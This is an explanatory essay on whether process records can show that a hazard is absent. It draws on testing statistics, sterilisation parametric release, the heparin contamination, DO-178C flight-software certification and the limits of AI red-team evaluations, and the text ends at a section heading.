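# Process records as evidence that a hazard is absent: aviation, medicine, nuclear power and AI

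## Absence claims and the limits of testing

An *absence claim* is a claim that a particular hazard, fault or capability is not present in a system, or is rarer than a stated level. One example is the claim that an airliner's flight-control software, which turns the pilot's control inputs into movements of the rudder and elevators, will cause a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours of flight. Companies make such claims about many products that could kill people. A drug company claims that its vials contain no live microbes, and an AI company may claim that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon.

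A regulator deciding whether to accept such a claim can use two kinds of evidence. *Product evidence* comes from the finished product: tests, analysis of the code, failures in use. *Process evidence* concerns how people made and checked it. Most process evidence reaches the regulator as *process records*, which are documents made during development, production or checking that show who did what and with what result. Someone is accountable for their accuracy. Examples include the sheet an operator signs when a steriliser reaches its set temperature and the signed minutes of a code review. *Full disclosure* would mean giving the regulator everything needed to check the claim independently, such as source code, designs, recipes or the weights of an AI model (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it behaves). Makers often refuse this, usually to protect trade secrets, and offer process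 records instead.

Psychologists similarly distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how the two affect people's judgements, and the experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that this advantage survives outside the laboratory, because staff in real organisations know which procedures the evaluator likes and can follow them as a ritual, then cite them as an excuse. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, pooled nine experiments and found that neither kind was better overall. Process accountability was associated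 with better work on simple tasks and outcome accountability with better work on complex ones. For rare hazards, though, pure outcome accountability has an obvious drawback, because the outcome is a crash that may not happen for decades.

### What a clean test run shows

If a product passes every test before it is used, that is some evidence that the hazard is absent, and one can calculate how strong that evidence is.

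If a hazard appears with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never appears is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. After *n* independent trials in which the hazard never appears, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is no higher than about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 ≈ −4.6.

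*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for the new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above 3%. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials without a complication. A sterility test on a few dozen vials can therefore rule out only fairly high contamination rates.

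The same calculation applies to AI. In red-team tests, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no harmful answers to 520 prompts (the size of one widely cited test set) puts the harm rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would still give none in such a test 59% of the time. Kaur does not conclude that clean results are worthless, and the arithmetic supports her. At the same confidence level, 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a harm rate of one in a hundred, while ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

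Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of roughly 150 independent ones. If the test prompts differ from what users will type, a clean run places no limit on the harm rate in use unless someone can justify an assumption linking test results to real use. Results also depend on chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found in its experiments that estimated failure rates were near zero when testers sampled only a few answers, and rose before settling as they sampled more.

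A better test provides more evidence from the same number of trials. If an expert attack would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a single failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. But establishing the nine-in-ten rate requires trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them.

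### A billion hours without a failure

In aviation, the target is too strict for the rule of three to be practical. Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration asks that catastrophic failure conditions arise less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from just one of the many systems on board.

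If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of running for *t* hours without one is e^(−λ*t*). Showing with 99% confidence that λ is below one in a billion requires a failure-free test long enough that e^(−λ*t*) = 0.01 when λ = 10⁻⁹, which gives *t* = 4.6 billion hours. One unit running day and night would need about 525,000 years without a failure. For 95% confidence, it would need about 342,000 years.

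In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. They put the expected wait for the first failure at 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that budgets for such equipment rarely allow for more than ten units.

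Testing is less impractical for a system that acts rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing for a computer that handles ten inputs a second falls to 16 days for a computer that handles one input a month. An emergency shutdown system that acts only on demand may be closer to the second case. Flight control systems handle inputs far more often, and engineers cannot reduce that rate to shorten testing.

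### Ways round the arithmetic

One hope was to extrapolate from the failure rate, which falls as engineers find and repair faults. A curve fitted to the fall might predict the rate after the last repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. But the fitted curve implied that reaching the target would take 23 repairs, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which frequently cause errors get caught early, so the ones left over are those that rarely cause them. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures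 would show that it had not.

Redundancy looked more promising. If three teams write the same program separately and the computers vote, the system fails only when two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, the program runs every second, and the versions fail independently, Butler and Finelli get a failure probability of about one in a hundred million for an hour's flight. Without independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would. Some inputs are hard, and separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Showing that a particular set of versions never fails together would require the same testing that redundancy was supposed to replace.

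Littlewood and Strigini also examined arguments from a good process. They reason in Bayesian terms, where an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have expected roughly a million before the test began, so nearly all the confidence must come from something other than the test.

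A developer's past success gives only modest confidence in its next system. Suppose a company has used the same method on *n* projects and every one met the target. If we start out knowing nothing about the method, the probability that the next project will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, so the next system has a one in twelve chance of falling short, which is far too high for flight software. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is generous. It assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but nobody has a convincing way to measure resemblance between software projects. It also assumes that somebody knows the old projects succeeded, and for most methods nobody has checked.

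They rate mathematical proof somewhat higher, but a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all the evidence helps a little, since a good process followed by a long test without failures justifies more confidence than either alone, but that confidence is still several orders of magnitude too low. They attribute the difficulty to a "paucity of evidence" that better statistics cannot fix.

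Both papers reach much the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli describe "a terrible bind" in which the choice is to relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up measuring whether software meets it. Aviation had in effect taken the second course. The committee behind its software standard had set no numerical targets for software errors because it decided that no available method gave trustworthy enough results, and the once-in-a-billion figure formally excludes software faults. In Littlewood and Strigini's critical summary, the policy requires a very low failure rate, but since nobody can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

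*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a newsletter article returning to the subject, noted that some readers had called this a caricature, but stood by the main argument. Cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that checks the test results could be trusted. Requirements had also grown stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for its predecessor at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini seem, from their tone, to have been most "astonished" by the state of knowledge about good practice. Engineers using a leading safety standard still could not agree on what they could claim by following it.

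They also changed their emphasis, now treating a record of good practice as evidence for the *probability of perfection*, because good practice aims to leave no faults at all. This probability, elsewhere called the *probability of fault-freeness*, is the degree of confidence that a system contains no fault able to cause the failure in question. On this account, a record of good practice does not directly support any particular failure rate. They also denied ever having set a universal limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although some who cited them had assumed they had. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

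### Disclosure to whom

None of these calculations depends on whether the source code is secret. If the aircraft maker disclosed all of it, the testing would still take 525,000 years. Disclosure matters because it allows other checks, such as analysing the code or repeating a proof, and which checks are possible depends on who receives the material.

The public usually sees a verdict and perhaps a summary. A buyer, such as an airline or a hospital, can require audits and certificates in the contract but may have no right to see the design. A regulator can often demand further documents and keep them confidential. A drug maker may therefore withhold a recipe from the public and hospitals but disclose it fully to the inspector who decides whether the drug can be sold. An inspector who gets only a summary does not have full disclosure, however much the company has published.

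### The competing views

Drug manufacturers and their regulators hold that records can support a claim of absence that no test of the finished product could support. They rely on a *validated process*, which experiments have shown to produce the required result whenever its measured settings stay within set limits. If the records show that the settings stayed within those limits, the manufacturer can release the batch.

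Civil aviation authorities accept as evidence a record of how engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more they demand of the record, but they do not convert the record into a failure rate.

Critics of that approach reply that a record of diligent work is evidence about the workers rather than the product. They argue that the case has to rest on an explicit claim about how the product will behave, backed by tests or analysis of the finished software.

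British nuclear regulators ask for both evidence that the maker produced the software well and an examination of the finished product by people independent of the maker. They do not let strength in one make up for weakness in the other.

Some reliability theorists, including Littlewood and Strigini, treat good practice as raising the probability that no fault exists. They would then combine that probability with a record of failure-free use.

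Experts also disagree about whether any of this applies to AI. Some think that records of training and testing, shared confidentially with outside evaluators, could support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Others think that nobody yet understands how training produces capabilities well enough for such records to show that one is absent.

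## Medicines: accepting sterilisation records in place of a sterility test

Some makers of injectable drugs sell batches without testing them for live microbes. They seal the product in its bag or vial, sterilise it with steam, and ship the batch if the record of the cycle is within limits set in advance. Regulators call this *parametric release*. It is probably the strongest case for process evidence, since a routine product test exists and regulators let firms drop it because they consider the records better evidence.

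### What the sterility test misses

In the usual sterility test, a laboratory takes a sample from the batch, often 20 units, and puts the contents into a culture medium where microbes can multiply. It then waits at least 14 days for growth while the manufacturer keeps the batch in storage, as Stevens-Riley, a microbiologist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in *Parametric Release*, an article in American Pharmaceutical Review.

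If 1% of the units in a batch are contaminated, a sterility test of 20 units will miss the contamination about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A batch with one contaminated unit in a thousand would pass about 98% of the time, and a batch with one in ten would pass about 12% of the time. With 95% confidence, 20 clean units rule out only contamination rates above about 14%.

Those figures are based on the assumption that any microbe in a sampled unit will grow. In *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010), the FDA notes that the prescribed media do not suit every organism and concludes that the test will typically detect only major errors that contaminate many units. Sadowski and Langille (2022), in *Parametric Release of Moist Heat Sterilized Products*, call the test "severely limited". They cite a case in which people relied too heavily on such tests when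 deciding what to do with irradiated anthrax spores.

### One survivor in a million

Laboratories can measure how fast steam kills microbes. At a given temperature, a population of bacterial spores (the dormant, heat-resistant form of some bacteria) falls tenfold in a fixed time, which microbiologists call the *D-value*. If a unit starts with *N*₀ spores, the expected number left after *t* minutes is *N*₀ × 10^(−*t*/*D*).

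If a unit carries a million resistant spores with a D-value of one minute, an average of one spore is left after six minutes. After another six, the expected number is one in a million. An expected number that small is almost exactly the probability that any spore is left, so a 12-minute cycle gives the unit a one-in-a-million chance of not being sterile.

This probability is the *sterility assurance level*. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* gives the international standard's definition as the probability of a single viable microorganism occurring on an item after sterilisation. Manufacturers write it as a power of ten, here 10⁻⁶. If every unit in a batch of 10,000 is at that level, the batch has about a 1% chance of containing at least one contaminated unit.

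No sterility test could confirm a contamination rate as low as one in a million. By the rule of three, a laboratory would have to test about three million units without a single positive to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that, and the test uses up every unit. Laboratory error would also produce false positives, which Stevens-Riley describes as common. If technicians contaminated only one sample in 100,000 during handling, three million sterile units would produce about 30 positives.

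Manufacturers therefore calculate the figure, partly by extrapolation. Once nearly all the spores are dead, too few remain to count, so experiments show only the upper part of the line and manufacturers assume that it continues straight down. Such lines can flatten out near the bottom, which is one explanation for the live virus in Cutter Laboratories' polio vaccine in 1955. Because of this risk, regulators insist on a wide margin. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, advises inspectors in its *Guidance on Parametric Release* (2001) to consider only processes with large safety margins. Manufacturers also validate their cycles with spores chosen for their heat resistance, and a normal unit of product carries far fewer than a million microbes, most of them much easier to kill.

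Two steriliser loads are alike in ways that a thermometer and a clock can measure, and steam kills the spores in both at the same rate. Littlewood and Strigini's objection to arguing from past projects, that nobody can measure how alike those projects are, is therefore much weaker here.

### From validation to release

The manufacturer must first show that the cycle works. Engineers put temperature probes around the chamber and inside the containers, because steam may reach some parts of a load late and a large bag of liquid heats slowly. They also place *biological indicators* (carriers holding a known number of spores of known resistance) in the load and run the cycle at its minimum settings. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), in its *Guideline on Parametric release* (2022) for veterinary medicines, expects heat studies from at least three runs. PIC/S expects the manufacturer to repeat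 validation at least once a year and to cover every combination of steriliser, cycle and load within two years.

Because the temperature rises and falls during a cycle, engineers convert the whole temperature record into equivalent minutes at about 121 °C. The total, F₀, is the integral of 10^((*T* − 121)/10) over the length of the cycle, so a minute at 111 °C counts as a tenth of a minute. The FDA notes in its current policy, *CPG Sec. 490.200 Parametric Release of Parenteral Drug Products* (2012), that an error of half a degree near 121 °C changes the calculated kill by about 10%. PIC/S sets a minimum F₀ of 8 for manufacturers that do not use a standard pharmacopoeia cycle. For spores with a D-value of one minute, an F₀ of 8 gives eight tenfold reductions, which achieves a one-in-a-million chance of a surviving spore only if the unit starts with no more than 100 of them.

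This is why the manufacturer has to count the microbes in filled units before sterilisation. The count is called the *bioburden*. *Annex 17* (2018) of the European Commission's manufacturing rules calls for a count for each batch, based on worst-case sampling. Staff must also identify any organism they find, to confirm that it does not form spores. The microbes' resistance matters as much as their number. If their D-value were two minutes rather than one, the same 12-minute cycle would leave an average of one survivor in a unit that started with a million. Under the FDA's policy, a load fails if the manufacturer finds an organism more resistant than the validation spores and lacks the data to calculate whether the cycle killed it.

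Instruments record time, temperature and pressure during the cycle. Each load also carries a *load monitor*, which can be a temperature probe, a biological indicator or a chemical indicator that responds to heat over time. The monitor gives evidence that the load went through the steriliser, which even a perfect cycle record alone would not prove. A mix-up of sterilised and unsterilised stock is one of the few failures that a sterility test might well catch, so PIC/S inspectors look for physical barriers such as fences and one-way gates. They also check that the number of units entering the steriliser matches the number leaving it and the number up for release.

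Before release, at least two independent systems must check the sterilisation record against the specification. The European Commission accepts two people, or a validated computer system and one person. Under PIC/S's checklist, staff also confirm that the steriliser has had its planned maintenance, its instruments are calibrated, and the microbiologist and the sterility engineer have reviewed any unplanned repair.

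If a single *critical parameter* is outside its limits, the manufacturer must reject the load and investigate. Critical parameters are those that directly affect how well the cycle kills microbes, such as time at sterilising temperature, and the load monitor's result always counts as one. The FDA lets staff release a load that was outside its limits for a *key parameter*, such as the time the chamber took to heat up, if they document a good reason. A rejected load can go through a second full cycle only if the quality unit agrees and, for a drug that needs FDA approval, the approved application describes that step.

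Under both American and European rules, a manufacturer may not use a sterility test to release a load that has failed on its sterilisation records, even if the samples come back clean. A load with 1% of its units contaminated would pass the test 82% of the time, and a sterile one would pass nearly always. A pass therefore raises the odds that the load is sterile, rather than contaminated at that level, by a factor of only about 1.2.

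### From the first approvals to the current rules

The FDA first approved parametric release in 1985, for certain injectable products sold in large volumes. Its first policy, *Sec. 460.800 Parametric Release*, followed in October 1987. The policy already set the one-in-a-million target, requiring a cycle that reduces the microbes present to one and then adds six more tenfold reductions as a safety factor. But it made rejection automatic only if more than one critical parameter failed, and it let manufacturers use biological indicators to judge the kill if a broken instrument left one critical parameter unmeasured. The 2012 revision removed both allowances.

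European rules took shape in the same period and differ mainly in scope. The FDA's policy covers only products sterilised by moist heat, although in its 2010 guidance the agency invites firms to discuss other methods, such as radiation. The European Commission also allows dry heat and ionising radiation. Its 2018 revision of its rules made parametric release one form of *real-time release testing*, in which measurements during manufacture replace tests on many kinds of finished product, including tablets. The EMA's *Real time release testing* guideline revised the older guideline on parametric release without adding requirements.

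Regulators in the United States and Europe accept sterilisation records in place of a sterility test only if the manufacturer sterilises the product in its final sealed container. This excludes drugs that heat or radiation would destroy, including many protein drugs. Their manufacturers filter the liquid and fill the containers in a sterile room, so no later step kills microbes that get in during filling.

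A firm that wants to stop testing in the United States needs the FDA's approval first. The 2010 guidance is formally a set of recommendations, but it lists what the FDA's reviewers expect to see:

- a full description of the sterilisation cycle and its validation, or a reference to where the FDA already holds them
- the critical parameters, their upper and lower limits, and the reasons for choosing them
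- the product, its container and the loading patterns
- the plan for monitoring microbes before sterilisation
- the type of load monitor, what it measures and why it sits where it does
- a risk assessment that draws on experience with this product or a similar one
- a written acknowledgement that the parameters replace the sterility test and that no test result will overrule a failure
- revised release records naming parametric release as the method.

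The firm also accepts that any unit must still pass a sterility test if someone does one later, for example while investigating a complaint.

PIC/S considers it unlikely that a completely new product would qualify for release without a sterility test, because inspectors first want to see a period of satisfactory tests. They also want the company to have a good to excellent record of complying with manufacturing rules. Stevens-Riley adds that data from a similar product, made with a similar cycle at the same plant, may replace the new product's own test results. Early tests cannot show that at most one unit in a million is non-sterile, but they can expose a process that is going badly wrong.

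### Why many firms still test

Few American firms have adopted parametric release. Almost three decades after the first approval, Stevens-Riley counted 12 companies with FDA permission to use it for one or more products. The second company did not apply until 1996. After the FDA published its newer guidance, only two firms applied and one succeeded. Stevens-Riley suspects that companies do not know enough about the benefits, which include quicker release, less storage and no false positives to investigate. She also cites the need for production history and uncertainty about the role of load monitors as practical obstacles. In 2022, Sadowski and Langille were still presenting their article as a first step towards wider use.

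Firms may also have a commercial reason for caution, since parametric release commits them to rejecting a load after one bad reading, whatever a sterility test would have shown. PIC/S records an alternative view that the test provides the last chance to detect a failure. Its guidance also notes that technicians handling the product during testing have in the past found leaks and other faults that no other check had caught. Where that has happened, PIC/S wants the company to introduce a replacement check before it drops the test. These are reasonable grounds for having people handle the product, but they do not make the sterility test any better at finding rare contamination.

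### The heparin contamination

Manufacturers know about the hazard discussed above and have designed a process to remove it. In 2007 and 2008, a different kind of hazard got into heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

Heparin comes mainly from pig intestines. At the time, small workshops in China extracted the raw material, consolidators pooled it, and larger plants refined it into the active ingredient. In January 2008, American health authorities began receiving reports of severe allergic reactions in dialysis patients, some dating back to November 2007. Investigators traced the reactions to heparin sold by Baxter, which supplied about half of the US market. Its active ingredient came from the Changzhou SPL plant. In March the FDA identified the contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, according to *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), from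 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). It is probably not found in nature, but chemists can make it from a cheap arthritis supplement. It makes the body produce bradykinin, which widens the blood vessels, and *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes the resulting fall in blood pressure as the most likely cause of many of the deaths.

Millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin, according to *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014). The number who died of it is uncertain. The FDA's *Information on Adverse Event Reports and Heparin* lists 246 reported deaths of heparin patients between January 2007 and May 2008. Of these, 149 involved allergic symptoms or low blood pressure, compared with three such reports in all of 2006. But the FDA warned that these symptoms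 did not cause every one of the deaths, and nearly all the reports arrived in 2008, when publicity may have prompted doctors to review earlier cases. According to the GAO, FDA staff examined 94 deaths in detail and judged that heparin was a probable or likely cause of three. Those three reports did not include lot numbers, so nobody could tell whether the heparin had been contaminated.

The official test of the finished heparin ingredient measured how strongly a sample slowed clotting, on the assumption that a contaminated sample would be weaker than a pure one, as *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains. The adulterant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, also slows clotting, so the adulterated heparin passed.

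The process records were no better as evidence. Changzhou SPL told the FDA that it had completed two successful validation studies, in 2002 and 2004. In its *Warning Letter* (2008), the FDA replied that neither study had established whether the process could adequately remove impurities. That is like validating a steriliser without measuring how many spores it kills. The firm had also used raw material from a workshop that it had rated "unacceptable" in a preliminary audit. Even so, Strunce (2008), testifying to Congress for the supplier, said that the company made its heparin under good manufacturing practice and that the product met pharmacopoeia standards. The product may have met the standards in force at the time.

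Inspectors had not provided an independent check. The GAO found that the FDA had inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis. The FDA had never inspected Changzhou SPL before approving its use. An FDA official admitted that this was because reviewers had relied on the inspection records of a plant with a similar name (The Pharma Letter, *FDA says clerical mix-up led to heparin plant inspection failure*, 2008). When inspectors did go to China, one consolidator would not let them walk through its laboratory or see its records, and the FDA classified that visit as "no action indicated".

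Defenders of process records can fairly say that Changzhou SPL had not followed the method, since it had no validated step for removing impurities and ignored its own audit. But Nelson (2008), a congressional committee staff member, testified that contaminated heparin had reached 11 countries from about 12 Chinese sources. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, told Congress that inspecting Changzhou SPL alone would not have prevented the problem, according to BioPharm International's *Heparin products target deliberate adulteration says Baxter CEO*.

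The adulteration also seems to have happened before the material reached any plant with serious controls. The FDA never found the original source, but *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* reports laboratory evidence that the contaminants were added deliberately in the first steps of production. Later plants could therefore have kept faultless temperature charts and signed records while refining adulterated material.

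Parametric release also assumes that the hazard does not adapt to the limits set to control it. This is true of spores in a steriliser, but a person who wants to sell fake heparin can look up the official test and choose a substance that passes it. The GAO cites researchers who thought the adulterant was designed with prior knowledge of how it would affect clotting.

One heparin manufacturer appears to have avoided the contamination. The Senate Finance Committee (2008) reported that the company had set up a traceable supply chain in 2003, with strict controls on extraction and purification. The committee credited the tracing system and knew of no other heparin maker with one like it. But the company was already using one of the two tests that the FDA later required of everyone, so its success doesn't show whether better records would have been enough without a better test.

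The FDA's main remedy was to test the product. By October 2009, the official American standard required two laboratory methods, nuclear magnetic resonance and chromatography, to confirm that a sample was heparin and contained no oversulfated chondroitin sulfate. Of 141 samples of imported heparin that the FDA had collected by June 2010, three contained the adulterant, one of them from a shipment that arrived months after the crisis had officially ended. Testing works better here than for sterility because an adulterant mixed through a whole lot shows up in any sample, provided that the laboratory knows what to look for. Tracing the raw material has proved harder. RAPS (2020), a regulatory affairs society, reported that the FDA had warned another Chinese maker of crude heparin that its quality system put the traceability of all its drugs in doubt.

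## Aviation: certifying software by the record of how it was made

Aviation authorities treat a complete record of disciplined, independently checked work as grounds for confidence that flight software has no catastrophic fault. A drug maker can measure how fast steam kills spores, but nobody has a comparable measurement for the faults that programmers leave in flight software, and the authorities do not ask for one.

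The method comes from DO-178C, a standard that the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its stated purpose, quoted in Appéré and Bello's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews*, is to guide the production of software that does its job "with a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements". The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way, though not the only way, to satisfy the safety regulations. A company that uses the standard for this purpose must follow every part of it that applies.

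### How the hazard sets the level

Before anyone applies DO-178C, engineers assess what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains that the software's level depends on the worst outcome it could contribute to. The level determines how many *objectives* the developer must meet. An objective is a result to achieve and document, such as source code that matches the detailed requirements.

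| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B: a stricter test of coverage, described below, and a check on any machine code that the compiler adds without a counterpart in the source code. The levels differ more in who does the checking. For some objectives the standard requires independence, which Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains as verification by someone who did not produce the item. A table from Rapita Systems, a maker of testing tools, shows this requirement for about 30 objectives at Level A, about 20 at Level B and fewer than ten at Level C.

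The same table lists a maximum failure rate for each level, including one in a billion for Level A and one in ten million for Level B. The two extra objectives and additional independent checking required for Level A do not show that its software fails a hundred times less often than Level B software. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that reviewers mostly examine written requirements and code, whereas a failure rate describes a running program.

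### One requirement, from plan to problem report

An invented example shows what the records contain. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after touchdown to reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they rose in flight, the aircraft might crash, so their control software would probably be Level A. Suppose the software must raise them if the thrust levers are at idle and the left or right main wheels are on the ground.

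The developer first writes plans for development, verification, version control and quality assurance, an overall plan for certification, and house standards for requirements, design and code. These documents commit the developer in advance to how it will build and check the spoiler function.

Engineers then write the requirement into the software specification and link it to the aircraft-level requirement it came from. They break it down into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from, and a programmer turns those into source code. Because they record every link, an auditor can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, or trace code back to the reason for it. At each step a reviewer checks the new item against the one it came from and records the result.

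Testers write test cases from the requirements and specify the expected result of each. Suppose one test fails because the programmer typed "or" where the requirement has "and". The tester opens a problem report, the programmer corrects the code, a reviewer checks the correction, and the testers repeat the affected tests. The version-control records show which build contains the fix. Quality assurance staff check separately that everyone followed the plans. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003), the company should address every software problem report before certification.

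Problem reports are a normal part of development. But Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini write that nobody expects to find a fault during the final assurance work, and that finding one would cast serious doubt on the whole development process.

### Measuring what the tests exercised

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code ran during the tests. If tests written from the requirements don't run some of the code, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something no requirement calls for. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false.

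Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage*. A *condition* is a true-or-false expression with no "and" or "or" in it, such as "the left wheels are on the ground". A *decision* can be a single condition or several combined. According to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024), the tests must make every condition and every decision true at least once and false at least once, and must show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision.

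In the spoiler example, A is "left wheels on the ground", B is "right wheels on the ground" and C is "thrust levers at idle". The decision is (A or B) and C. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage* shows with the same expression how little the weaker criteria require. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, are enough to give every condition, and the decision, both values.

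Those two tests would also pass if the programmer had written "A or B or C" by mistake. That program would raise the spoilers in flight whenever the pilot pulled the thrust levers back to idle, as pilots routinely do when descending. The Level A criterion needs four tests:

| Test | A: left wheels down | B: right wheels down | C: levers at idle | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | true | yes |
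| 2 | false | false | true | no |
| 3 | false | true | true | yes |
| 4 | true | false | false | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that changing A alone can change the outcome. Tests 2 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 show it for C. The faulty program fails test 2 because it raises the spoilers with no wheels on the ground.

Trying every combination would take eight tests here, but the number doubles with each added condition. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) describes the Level A criterion as a practical compromise for this reason. A decision with 20 different conditions has more than a million combinations, but 21 tests can often meet the criterion.

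Meeting the criterion does not prove that the code is right. Suppose the programmer had written the "or" to mean "one or the other but not both". All four tests would pass with full coverage, but the spoilers would stay down when both sets of wheels were on the ground, as they are after almost every landing. A tester working from the requirement would surely include an ordinary landing and find the fault. But if the requirement is wrong, tests based on it can pass with full coverage and leave the error in place.

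Developers can also weaken the criterion by reading it narrowly. If "decision" covers only the points where a program branches, a programmer can calculate (A or B) and C beforehand, store the answer and branch on the stored value, so that two tests are enough. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* reports that a position paper on certification rejected this reading. An auditor can check a coverage claim without a coverage tool by following the five steps in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues from NASA, the FAA and two manufacturers.

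### What the authority sees

The developer normally submits only three documents: the certification plan, an index of the exact files and versions that make up the software, and a summary of what it did and which problems remain open. It keeps the rest, including the source code, test procedures and review records, but must make any of it available when the FAA asks. According to Rapita Systems, companies sometimes submit test results as well, but are not expected to submit the test procedures.

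The FAA's 2003 guidelines described four reviews, usually at the developer's site:

- a planning review, once the company had completed and checked most of its plans and standards
- a development review, typically when at least half of the requirements, design and code was complete
- a verification review, typically when at least half of the verification and test data was complete
- a final review, after the last build and all the verification.

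The early reviews let the authority correct a bad plan before the company has spent years following it. The FAA's reviewers could record a *finding*, meaning a failure to show that the software met an objective, or an *observation*, which was only a suggestion.

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) cut part of this chapter to allow more flexibility. Its replacement, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), does not fix the number of reviews, which may be zero. The number depends on the software level, how novel the product is, the company's experience with the standard and the designees available to help.

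In both versions, sampling is the main method. A reviewer may follow a requirement through the design and code to the test results, or examine a selection of quality assurance records. If the reviewer traces 30 randomly chosen requirements and finds every link in order, then by the rule of three, up to about 10% of the others could still have gaps. Reviewers can improve on random sampling by choosing the riskiest parts, and they may look for more gaps if they find one. A clean sample is still better evidence that the company generally followed its method than that a particular line of code is correct.

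An inspector also has to confirm that the software on the aircraft is the software the records describe. In a *conformity inspection*, the FAA checks that staff took the right files from the controlled library, followed the approved loading instructions and verified the version numbers. The inspection does the same job as the load monitor in a steriliser.

### Letting the manufacturer's engineers make findings

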